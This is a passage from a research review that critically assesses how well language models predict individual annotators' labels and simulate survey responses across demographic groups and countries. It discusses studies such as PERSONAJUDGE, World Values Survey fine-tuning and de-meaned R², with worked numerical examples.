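Lo and colleagues added a few labels from each test user to RoBERTa's training data, so these users were no longer entirely new to the model. On DICES, with the test conversations excluded, an ID and a few labels gave a macro-F1 of 43.4, compared with 40.0 for traits without labels. The text-only score of 34.0 is a poor reference point for both. IDs with a few labels made no difference on MD-Agreement, raised the score by 0.4 points on MHS, and lowered it by 2.1 points on EPIC and 5.5 on BREXIT. A few labels may not be enough for RoBERTa to learn what a new ID token means.

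An earlier method avoids learning each person from scratch. Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, work in two stages:

1. Collect many labels from a small group of annotators and train a shared model with a separate output for each of them.
2. Collect a few labels from each new annotator, make a copy of the shared model, and train the copy on those labels.

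The second group is new to the shared model, but each copy has trained on labels from the person it predicts. Golazizian and colleagues report that adding a new annotator this way raised F1 by 9% on BREXIT and by 4% on 2,000 Reddit posts that 24 people had labelled for moral content. They also found that, compared with training on all the labels, the method did 2% better on moral content with a quarter of the labels and 4% better on hate speech with half of them. So a dataset builder with a fixed budget may do better to collect a few labels from many people than to have everyone label everything.

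The choice of texts for the new person to label matters when one answer is rare. In BREXIT, about 13% of labels are "hate", so five randomly chosen texts would contain no "hate" label about half the time. Golazizian and colleagues therefore also tried choosing texts that the first group disagreed about, or equal numbers of texts that most of the first group had labelled as hate and texts that most had not. Another option was to balance the sample by the new person's own labels, which is possible only in an experiment where the researchers already have them.

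Training a separate copy of a model for every person takes a lot of storage. Ignatev and colleagues reduce this with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Theirs takes an annotator's ID and a RoBERTa layer number, and produces the two thin LoRA matrices that adjust that layer for that person. Training changes only the hypernetwork, which has about 5.6 million trainable parameters, compared with about 125 million for two earlier methods whose performance it roughly matches.

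The paper's tests included no new people, although its title contains the word "adaptation". If an annotator in the test data was missing from training, the researchers moved that person's labels into the training data. They acknowledge that the hypernetwork can't make predictions for an unseen annotator, and suggest using the weights of the most similar known annotator, perhaps judged by demographics. This is risky because, as in the earlier example, one person's tendencies can be a worse guide to somebody with the same profile than no information.

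In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) also tested only known annotators. Adding a layer to BERT for each of 23 annotators raised macro-F1 on new tweets from 62.6 to 72.8. The annotators had each labelled thousands of tweets on average, so the gain is weak evidence of what a model could learn from five labelled tweets per person.

### Thirty-two evaluators

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SIGDIAL conference, includes the comparison with somebody else's labels. In the study, 32 trained evaluators read conversations with two possible chatbot replies and chose the better reply or "neutral". They judged which reply was more helpful in one task and which was more harmless in the other. Each task had 21 evaluators, who made 100 judgments each, and ten people did both tasks.

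The researchers then prompted four language models with one to eight of an evaluator's judgments and had the models predict 60 other judgments by the same person. They did not fine-tune the models, so the examples in the prompt were the models' only information about each evaluator. The conversations come from a public dataset and may have been in the models' pretraining data, but without these evaluators' judgments.

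The table shows average accuracy in percent over the four models and four kinds of example, some of which included more than the judgment itself:

| Examples from the evaluator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| One | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| Two | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Four | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Eight | 50.3 | 51.9 |

One example didn't help, and using more than four added almost no improvement. The gains depended on whose examples the model saw. When He and colleagues replaced an evaluator's examples with another person's, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Both drops were statistically significant. Other people's examples did no better than none, so the models were probably not just learning the task.

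Predictions were more accurate when the examples included evaluators' reasons as well as their judgments. After each task, the evaluators watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. Examples with these explanations gave average accuracies of 50.5% and 53.7%, compared with 48.9% and 50.1% for judgments alone. Records of clicks and reading time made the predictions worse. However, explanations took about five times as long per item to collect as the click records.

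The best result on harmlessness was 58.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, 9.9 points above the same model without examples. The researchers tested 64 combinations of model, number of examples and kind of example, and the p-value of 0.046 isn't corrected for picking the best one. They also drew the examples only once for each evaluator and combination. The average gains, 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness, are a safer guide to how much examples help these models, all of which are far behind current ones.

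He and colleagues found that a much simpler method, always guessing the evaluator's own most common answer, did about as well as the language models. The language models were 1.9 points less accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant.

The way the researchers chose the examples may be partly responsible. To predict whether an evaluator would answer "neutral", the models were given about as many neutral judgments as preferences, regardless of that person's actual habits. The examples therefore didn't show how often each person answered "neutral", which is one of the most useful facts about them. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often answered "neutral" on one also tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). Giving the model how often the person chose each answer might improve its predictions with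 almost no extra effort.

He and colleagues see better evidence of individual prediction in the judgments where an evaluator disagreed with the majority. Predicting the majority answer is always wrong on these judgments. With a few examples, the language models were right 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness, only slightly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing at random among three answers.

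## Groups and countries missing from the training data

The tests on new annotators described so far all drew their training and test annotators from the same pool. The five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used to fine-tune Llama 3 include annotations only from people in the United States. A random annotator split therefore measures how well a model predicts new annotators who are about as similar as possible to those in its training data.

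In the earlier variance example, a model that predicts every text's average rating among Americans has a mean squared error of 100 for a new American. Suppose people in another country react differently to some of the texts, and their average ratings differ from the American ones by a mean square of 20. The model's error there would be 120, and testing only on American annotators would miss the extra 20.

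### New people, new combinations and new groups

| Who is new | Example | What training still contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person from a known group | One more White woman aged 30 to 34 with a college degree | Labels from people with the same profile |
| A new combination of known attributes | An Asian woman, when training has Asian men and White women | Labels from people who share some of her attributes |
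| A new group or country | A Kenyan, when training has only Americans | Labels from other populations |

A model can handle a new combination of demographic attributes by adding up what it has learned about each one, but this works only if the attributes don't interact. In the safety ratings, the gender difference among Asian raters was the reverse of that among White raters, so a model trained without any Asian women would probably adjust its predictions for them in the wrong direction.

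An ordinary annotator split already includes some new demographic combinations, because some held-out annotators have unique profiles. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't score these annotators separately.

Entire demographic groups can also be nearly absent. In the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data, Occhipinti and colleagues found only one annotator in their seventies and one in their eighties. They removed both age groups, along with non-binary annotators, Hispanic or Latino annotators, and those with the lowest level of education, because these groups had too few annotators for reliable comparisons. Their results on which groups models misjudge therefore don't cover the groups with the least data.

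### What models know about groups without fine-tuning

When researchers prompt a model without fine-tuning it, the model relies on pretraining for every group. Prompting experiments therefore give an idea of how much pretraining could help a fine-tuned model with groups missing from the fine-tuning data.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model's predicted distribution of ratings with the ratings that a group's members gave the same text. Their similarity score is 1 for a perfect match and falls by 0.25 for each scale point that the average rating would have to move to produce one. Without a profile, instruction-tuned models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by 0.047 on average, or about 0.2 scale points. The gap's size is uncertain because many texts have only one rating from a Black annotator, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When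 the researchers kept one random rating per group, the gap shrank, but all 12 models still matched White annotators better.

Adding a profile worsened the match for Black annotators by 0.033 over the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the match on offensiveness worsened by 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132), or about a third of a scale point. For White men, the match improved by 0.009 over the three tasks.

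The models may still have learned something about the groups despite these losses. The study also reports how far each profile moved the average rating, which is enough to calculate the difference between the predictions for two groups. The table compares this difference with the real one, in points on the five-point scale. "Base" models have had no instruction tuning.

| Task | Comparison | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
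| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.12 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 |

For offensiveness ratings, the base models predicted the difference between Black and White annotators almost exactly. The instruction-tuned models overestimated it and also predicted a gender difference that hardly exists. For politeness ratings, both kinds of model predicted the racial difference in the wrong direction.

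Even a shift in the right direction can make predictions worse if the model's ratings are already too high. Suppose a model rates a comment 2.6, while the average across all annotators is 2.0 and the average among Black annotators is 2.2. Raising the prediction for Black annotators to 2.9 correctly reflects that they rate the comment higher than average, but it increases the error from 0.4 to 0.7. This seems to have happened on offensiveness, where the models whose ratings rose most after they received a profile also lost the most similarity to people's ratings (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the models' ratings were too low on average (2.5, compared with 3.3 from people), so profiles that raised them improved the match. Yet only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

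Longer profiles don't solve the problem. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Some of their results:

| Task | Model | Attributes in the prompt | Kappa without | Kappa with |
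| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Mistral | LGBT status and political affiliation | 0.276 | 0.323 |
| Offensiveness | Qwen | Race | 0.205 | 0.256 |
| Offensiveness | Gemma | Age | 0.248 | 0.152 |
| Politeness | Llama | Race | 0.349 | 0.252 |
| Politeness | DeepSeek | Race | 0.244 | 0.101 |

Where profiles helped, the best ones usually had one to three attributes, and the full profile was never best. This is partly because the eight attributes in the toxicity data allow 56 profiles of three attributes but only one of all eight, and the best of 56 scores tends to beat a single score by luck. But luck alone would favour profiles of four attributes, since there are 70 of those, so the extra attributes probably did some harm.

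Choosing the best profile also requires people's ratings to compare the model's predictions with, and a researcher simulating a missing group doesn't have them. Kamruzzaman and colleagues looked for a shortcut, but the attributes that most influenced people's ratings weren't reliably the ones that improved a model's predictions. None of the 25 correlations they calculated was significant, though each covered only five to nine attributes.

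### Annotators outside the United States

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examines whose ratings models resemble when the prompt has no profile. Its dataset has annotators from many world regions and contains 4,554 online messages, with an average of 32 offensiveness ratings each. The four models tested were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

For each human rating, the researchers calculated a score that is high when the model gave that rating a low probability. They summarised each annotator by the quartiles of these scores. They summarised the model in the same way, using only the texts where it gave a rating that no annotator had given. They then selected the quarter of annotators whose summaries were closest to the model's. If a model were equally close to every group, this quarter would include about 25% of each group.

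When the model's summary came from three other datasets, the nearest quarter included 21% to 22% of the 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and 28% to 29% of the 133 women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues call this pattern robust and suspect that it comes from the pretraining data.

The groups are too small to support that conclusion. An even share would put 42 of the sub-Saharan African men and 33 of the women from Oceania in the nearest quarter, which had about six fewer of these men and five more of these women. Chance alone typically produces deviations of this size, and these were the two most extreme of ten groups. The results barely changed between models and datasets, but this consistency adds little because the annotators were the same people every time. When the model's summary came from the annotators' own dataset, the share of sub-Saharan African men in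 the nearest quarter varied from 13% to 27% depending on the model. The share of women from Oceania was above 25% with all four models, which is somewhat better evidence.

Lai and colleagues also note that sub-Saharan African men were the largest group in the dataset, and infer that recruiting more annotators isn't enough to bring models' ratings closer to a group's. But these models never trained on the annotators' ratings, so the number of annotators couldn't have made a difference.

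### Why a group is easier to predict than its members

In experiments on surveys, models have had more success with unseen groups, partly because they predict the distribution of a group's answers rather than each person's answer. In the earlier example of two groups with mean ratings of 2.75 and 3.05, knowing the group didn't help to guess individual ratings. But a model that ignored groups and predicted the same distribution for both, halfway between the real ones, would be off by an average of only 0.15 scale points for each group.

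When ratings are averaged over a large group, individual strictness and noise largely cancel out, leaving the text's general average and the group effect. A model can learn from other groups how people generally react to a kind of text, so it can come close to a missing group's distribution if that group isn't unusual. A high score on a group's distribution is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about the group. A drop in the score when the prompt names the wrong group or none is better evidence.

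### Unseen groups within one country

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers to 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey by the Pew Research Center. Each input is a question and one fact about a group, such as that it lives in the South. The models learn to give each answer a probability equal to the share of the group that chose it.

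Training covered 22 groups, and the researchers tested Llama 2 7B on 23 others, with new questions from the same panel. They measured the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual answers, and estimated a floor from how much a group's answers vary when one resamples its members. The last column shows how much of the gap between prompting and this floor the fine-tuning closed:

| Unseen group | Floor | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Gap closed |
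| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
| Aged 65 or older | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
| Very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 56% |
| Roman Catholic | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 37% |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
| Race "Other" | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

On average, fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap for unseen groups and 47% for the training groups. This is a large improvement, but on the training groups the prompted model had done little better than giving every answer the same probability (an average distance of 0.173 versus 0.178). Much of the gain could come from learning how Americans in general answer survey questions.

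Suh and colleagues therefore checked what happened when the prompt named a different group. People with similar levels of education give similar answers, and the fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern even though it had trained on only two of the six levels. It did the same for age, without having trained on any age group. The prompted model showed no such pattern. This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning on some groups can help a model distinguish others. However, the researchers didn't report how much of the 43% depends on naming the right group.

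The training data also reflected answers from people in the unseen groups, because those people belonged to other groups too. For example, answers from Americans aged 65 or older were included in the averages for men, women, Southerners, Protestants and Republicans, so only the description "65 or older" was new. Pew publishes individual answers, so researchers could run a stricter test by removing everyone aged 65 or older before calculating the other groups' averages.

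### Unseen countries

Holding out a country avoids this overlap, since each respondent belongs to only one country. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. They fine-tuned models on 46 countries and 150 questions. One test set had the eight African countries in their data, and another had 11 countries with a medium GDP, including Peru, Greece and Malaysia. Nigeria and Morocco were in both.

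As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a randomly chosen one. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as a similarity that is 1 when the predicted and actual distributions are identical:

| Countries | Questions | Prompted | Fine-tuned, random country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African | In training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
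| African | New | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium GDP | In training | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Medium GDP | New | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

On questions from training, fine-tuning raised the similarity for African countries by 0.231. When the prompt named a random country instead, the gain was still 0.176, so only about a quarter of the original gain depended on naming the right country. On new questions, that share was 16% for African countries and 10% for the others. The benefit of knowing the country is probably smaller than these shares, because a wrong name can make predictions worse than no name would.

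Some of the gain was also due to the model's poor performance before fine-tuning. The base version of the same model scored 0.768 on African countries when prompted and 0.858 after fine-tuning, a gain of only 0.090.

Still, the model predicted better with the right country than with a random one in every row, so it had some useful information about countries that were absent from its fine-tuning data. It may have inferred that Tunisians answer somewhat like Jordanians, who were in that data. The data included no country in sub-Saharan Africa, so for Kenya or Zimbabwe the model had to rely more on pretraining. The pretraining data may also have included published results of the survey itself, in which case these countries were not fully held out.

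A simple baseline predicts that a missing country will answer a known question like the average of the training countries. Cao and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.509 for this baseline on the African countries. That is hard to believe, because a model given a random country's name scored 0.826, and it would have learned its answers from those same training countries. Until someone checks the baseline, it is unclear whether the fine-tuned models beat a simple average.

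The predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did, with or without fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues caution against using any current model, specialised or not, to simulate survey results.

### Wrong averages, spreads and internal differences

A simulated population can have the right average and still be wrong about the people in it. Suppose a country has three regions of equal size, and three invented models predict each region's mean rating:

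| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Model that erases the differences | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model that exaggerates them | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Model that assigns them to the wrong regions | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured these errors separately on four World Values Survey questions, about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Their accuracy score measures how close a model comes to each group's answers. Their structure score measures whether the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the simulation, with 1 for the same ranking of differences and 0 for no relationship.

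Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. Sampling noise in the survey would keep even a perfect model below 1 on structure, but 0.06 is close to zero. The models included recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Some models produced at least as much variation between groups as the survey did, but rarely between the right groups.

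Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned six models on typical Mexican answers to other questions. Within Mexico, this raised the similarity between the simulated and actual overall answers by 0.038 but lowered the combined score for accuracy, variation and structure by 0.010. The training data had one target answer per question for all Mexicans, so the models couldn't learn from it how Mexicans differ from each other.

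Fine-tuning on individual answers can also reduce the spread of the simulated answers. Ziaei (2026, *The Limits of Simulated Societies*) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and tested it on six new questions. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while always giving a question's most common answer scored 52.6%. But the standard deviation of the simulated answers fell from 64% to 50% of the real one. For Nigeria it was only 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western, rich and democratic countries in the study. Making the model choose its answers more randomly hardly helped.

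The training data included all 12 countries, so this did not test the model on an unseen population. It shows that a model can simulate a varied population as nearly identical people even when its training data includes that population.

### Checking a simulation needs people from the group

The simulated answers alone don't reveal any of these errors. The three invented models above give the same national average, and their output doesn't show which regional pattern is real. A model's confidence doesn't reveal the errors either. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones about ratings that no annotator had given.

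Testing the simulation on other groups doesn't establish how accurate it is for a missing group, because errors differ from group to group. A researcher who tested the instruction-tuned models of Occhipinti and colleagues only on White men would have concluded that profiles help slightly, and would have missed that they made predictions worse for Black women.

How many people a check requires depends on the error. Suppose ratings of a text have a standard deviation of one point, and 50 people from the missing group rate it:

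| What the researcher wants to check | Margin of error (95%) |
| --- | --- |
| The group's average | about 0.28 points |
| The spread of its ratings | about 20% |
| The difference between 25 men and 25 women | about 0.55 points |

Fifty people are therefore enough to detect a badly wrong average or a collapse in spread like Nigeria's, but too few to check whether the simulation gets the differences between subgroups right. Those differences were at most 0.28 points in the comparisons by race and gender above, and measuring a difference with a margin of error of 0.28 points takes about 100 people in each subgroup.

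The check also needs a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated respondents with a lookup table built from other people's answers. The table uses answers from the closest demographic group that has data, then from the whole country, and finally from everyone who answered the question. For a country with no data, the table can only use answers from other countries, so a simulation is worth using only if it predicts better than their average.

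Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct a simulation. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) combines this approach with prompting and fine-tuning. In the simplest version, researchers simulate 1,000 people's answers and get an average of 3.4. They then ask 50 of those people the same question and find that the real answers average 0.6 points lower than the simulated ones, so they correct the estimate to 2.8. This fixes the average, but subtracting 0.6 from every simulated answer would not fix errors in the spread of answers or in the differences between men and women.

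## How much of a person's answer demographics can predict

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used surveys and experiments, not text labels, to measure how well language models predict the difference between one person's answer and the average answer. They could also estimate how much of that difference anyone could predict, because people in one dataset answered the same questions twice.

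### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three levels of fidelity in simulations of people's answers. A simulation has item-mean fidelity if its average answer to each question matches the average human answer, which they call the item mean. It has distributional fidelity if its answers also spread around that mean as people's answers do. It has individual fidelity if each person's predicted answer also differs from the item mean by the same amount, and in the same direction, as their actual answer.

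Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 60. The last column gives a measure explained below:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average error | De-meaned R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's answers | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | | |
| The average for everybody | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 0% |
| The right answers for the wrong people | 70 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0% |
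| The right order, but too low and too close together | 50 | 48 | 44 | 42 | 15 | 100% |

Predicting 60 for everybody gives a smaller error than a set of answers with exactly the right distribution, although it uses no information about any individual. Correlations across questions can also be high without such information. Some questions get much higher answers than others, so a model that predicts each question's mean for everybody will correctly predict which of a person's answers are high and which are low.

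Few researchers have checked for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using models as simulated respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean would have done. In one of the six, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated people from two-hour interviews. These reproduced the interviewees' survey answers 85% as accurately as the interviewees did themselves two weeks later. The item mean scored higher, at 92.6%, on a similar measure in another dataset.

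### Subtracting the item mean

To remove this advantage, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean m<sub>i</sub> from both the person's answer y<sub>ij</sub> and the prediction ŷ<sub>ij</sub>. They then correlate the two differences over all people and questions, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = corr(y<sub>ij</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>, ŷ<sub>ij</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>)²

A model that gives everyone the same answer to a question scores zero, so zero is the text-only baseline. The measure is also lenient. A correlation ignores the size of the predicted differences, so the predictions in the last row of the example score 100% although all of them are wrong.

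The next table shows results for four datasets. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 100, but its definition varies, so only the two accuracies in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy: model | Accuracy: item mean | De-meaned R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megastudy (18 studies) | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 (a long survey) | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
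| ANES (a US election survey) | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 (experiments held out from training) | Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

The item mean, estimated from other people's answers, was more accurate than the model in all four. The models did capture some information about individuals, though. When Ahn and colleagues paired each Megastudy participant with predictions made for someone else, and repeated this 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%.

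The ANES score comes mainly from two of its four questions, on party identification (18.75%) and ideology (21.42%). The score for patriotism was 0.05%. Political opinions tend to be correlated, so a few facts about someone's politics help a lot in predicting their other political answers, but they may not help as much in predicting whether that person finds a joke offensive.

Weak correlations also limit how many people a simulation can replace. If simulated and real answers to a question correlate at r, even unlimited simulated answers reduce the number of people needed to estimate the average by a fraction of only r². In the Megastudy, the average correlation for a single question was about 0.197, so a survey that needed 1,000 people would need about 39 fewer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Ahn et al., 2026) quotes a median correlation of 0.028, which would reduce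 the number by about one. The paper likewise argues that a simulation can behave realistically and still be no substitute for measuring people.

### How much is there to predict?

In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 people answered the same questions about four weeks apart. If somebody is 20 points above the item mean both times, the difference is probably lasting, but if it disappears the second time, it was noise that nobody could have predicted. People's differences from the item means had a correlation of 0.612 between the two rounds, so 61.2% of the variance around those means is stable and 38.8% is noise.

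The stable part has two components, which correspond to parts of the additive model from earlier in the report. The person signal is how far somebody is above or below the item mean on average over all questions, and combines the group effect with the person effect. The person-by-item signal is what remains for each particular question. Ahn and colleagues also estimated how much of each signal the predictions of GPT-4.1 mini recovered. All figures are percentages of the variance around the item means:

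| | All 49 questions | Own support for ten policies | Guesses of public support for them | Other 29 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person signal | 6.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 2.6 |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8 | 55.7 | 33.9 | 49.7 |
| Noise | 38.8 | 25.3 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Person signal recovered | 2.1 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 5.7 | 13.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

A perfect predictor would have a de-meaned R² of 61.2%, and the model's 5.28% is about 9% of that. Noise therefore isn't the main reason for its low score. A person's own earlier answer to the same question would score about 37% (0.612 squared), which is below the maximum because that answer contains noise too.

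This report has used invented shares throughout: 30% for lasting differences between people, 40% for person-by-text effects and 30% for noise. The measured person signal of 6.4% is much smaller than the invented 30%, but it comes from a mixture of 49 questions in which a tendency to give high answers doesn't mean much. Rating 50 comments for offensiveness is more like answering the policy questions, where people make the same kind of judgement ten times on one scale and the person signal was 18.9%. The signal might well be higher for offensiveness, since some people are stricter than others, but measuring it would require annotators to rate the same comments twice.

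### From demographics to a full record

The result closest to this report's question comes from the Megastudy. Its researchers, Peng and colleagues, gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about the same people, and Ahn and colleagues calculated the scores:

| Information in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | De-meaned R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 120 | 2.19% |
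| Summary of psychological traits | 500 | 2.50% |
| Full record | 2,100 | 4.44% |

The full record covers demographics, personality tests, cognitive tests and economic preferences from earlier surveys. Demographics alone scored about half as much as the full record. The gain over an empty prompt is clearly more than chance (95% interval 1.83 to 2.33 points) but tiny in practice. Explaining 2.19% of the variance reduces the typical error by about 1%, and only if the model adjusts its predictions by the right amount. That 2.19% is similar to the largest shares that Wang and colleagues estimated for single attributes in ratings of texts.

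Demographics recovered 3.11 points of the person-by-item signal, so they helped predict who would answer a particular question higher or lower. They recovered none of the person signal, which is the tendency of some people to give higher answers in general. A group effect that is the same on every text, as in the report's simplest example, would have produced the opposite pattern.

Newer models did no better with the full record. GPT-5 scored 2.19%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14% and DeepSeek R1 3.44%. These models picked their answers with some randomness, which lowers the score, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4.1 at its default setting, which scored 3.05%. All five are well behind the best current models, and nobody has published results on this test for the best ones. But the differences among the five give little reason to expect a generally more capable model to be better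 at telling people apart.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Two of the datasets have predictions from the same model with and without fine-tuning on people's answers. In both cases, fine-tuning made the predictions of individuals worse. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers and tested it on the Megastudy's new questions. The person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points. The spread of its answers came closer to the human spread, rising from 63% to 93% of it, but the gap between its average answers and people's grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points per question. Peng and colleagues note that the fine-tuned model also followed instructions less well, which may explain some of this.

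For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 500 people, and the recovered signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points. They don't say which 500 people they used, but their released predictions cover 1,557 people, almost exactly the number left over, so they probably tested the model on new people. However, they describe the fine-tuning as light and don't report how it worked, so the result is little evidence of what more thorough training could achieve.

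SocSci210 provides a better-documented test. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 170 experiments and held out 40. The held-out questions are all new, and so are the people, apart from anybody who took part in several experiments. That makes it close to a fully disjoint split:

| Model | Experiments used in training | Held-out experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned to reproduce people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
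| Fine-tuned to prefer people's answers to other answers | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The first model looks five times as good as GPT-4o mini on the experiments used in training, but does less than half as well on the held-out ones. The comparison can't measure exactly what fine-tuning added, because GPT-4o mini isn't the untuned version of the same model. But GPT-4o mini has no similar gap between the two sets of experiments, so the held-out ones don't seem to be harder.

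### A simple regression on new people

None of this means that the records contain nothing more. Ahn and colleagues also used them to fit a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question i, it predicts how far person j will be from the item mean as a weighted sum of the facts x<sub>jk</sub> in that person's record. It chooses the weights w<sub>ik</sub> that minimise

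Σ<sub>j</sub> (y<sub>ij</sub> − m<sub>i</sub> − Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>ik</sub>x<sub>jk</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>ik</sub>²

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. They trained it on four fifths of the participants, predicted the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every participant had been held out once.

This is an annotator split, so the people are new but the items are known. The regression scored 9.00% in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models. Some of what the item mean misses about new people can therefore be predicted, and considerably more than the language models predicted.

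The comparison is unfair to the language models, as Ahn and colleagues say themselves, because the models received no answers to the question. The regression could learn from over a thousand people that, for example, a certain personality score goes with a certain answer, while the language models had to guess the connection. A language model fine-tuned under an annotator split does get other people's labels for the same texts, but Llama 3 still gained almost nothing from its annotators' profiles. The difference may be that Llama 3 had four attributes per person, while the regression had demographics plus the results of many tests and questions. Ahn and colleagues don't report a regression on demographics alone, which would have been the most useful comparison for this report.

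Even 15.35% would reduce the typical error by only about 8%.

### From survey answers to text labels

The same regression would be impossible for most text datasets. It needs hundreds of answers to each question, and a comment in Pei and Jurgens' offensiveness data has eight or nine ratings. Xu and colleagues report an average of 3.3 in their data on doctors. The safety conversations come closest, with 123 ratings each, which is still few for estimating the weights of a long record. A model of text labels has to pool what it learns from different texts, such as that older people object more to swearing. If it pools the wrong texts, it will miss effects that a separate regression for each text would have found.

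For a text that nobody has labelled, a model also has to estimate the item mean from the wording. Where people's labels are available, the item mean may be even harder to improve on than in surveys. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels of sexist tweets to the tweets themselves. The other 8% includes the effects of demographics and everything else, including noise. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that facts about the annotators explained less than 10% of the variance in many text tasks.

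The best evidence that the survey results carry over comes from a test on texts with new raters. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on half of a dataset's raters and tested it on the other half, using five random splits. They compared a model given no information about the rater with models given the rater's demographics, some of the rater's own ratings, or a description of the rater's values that another model had written from those ratings.

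Each model's score was its log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. Log loss is more sensitive than macro-F1 because it also improves when the model gives that answer a higher probability but still predicts a different one.

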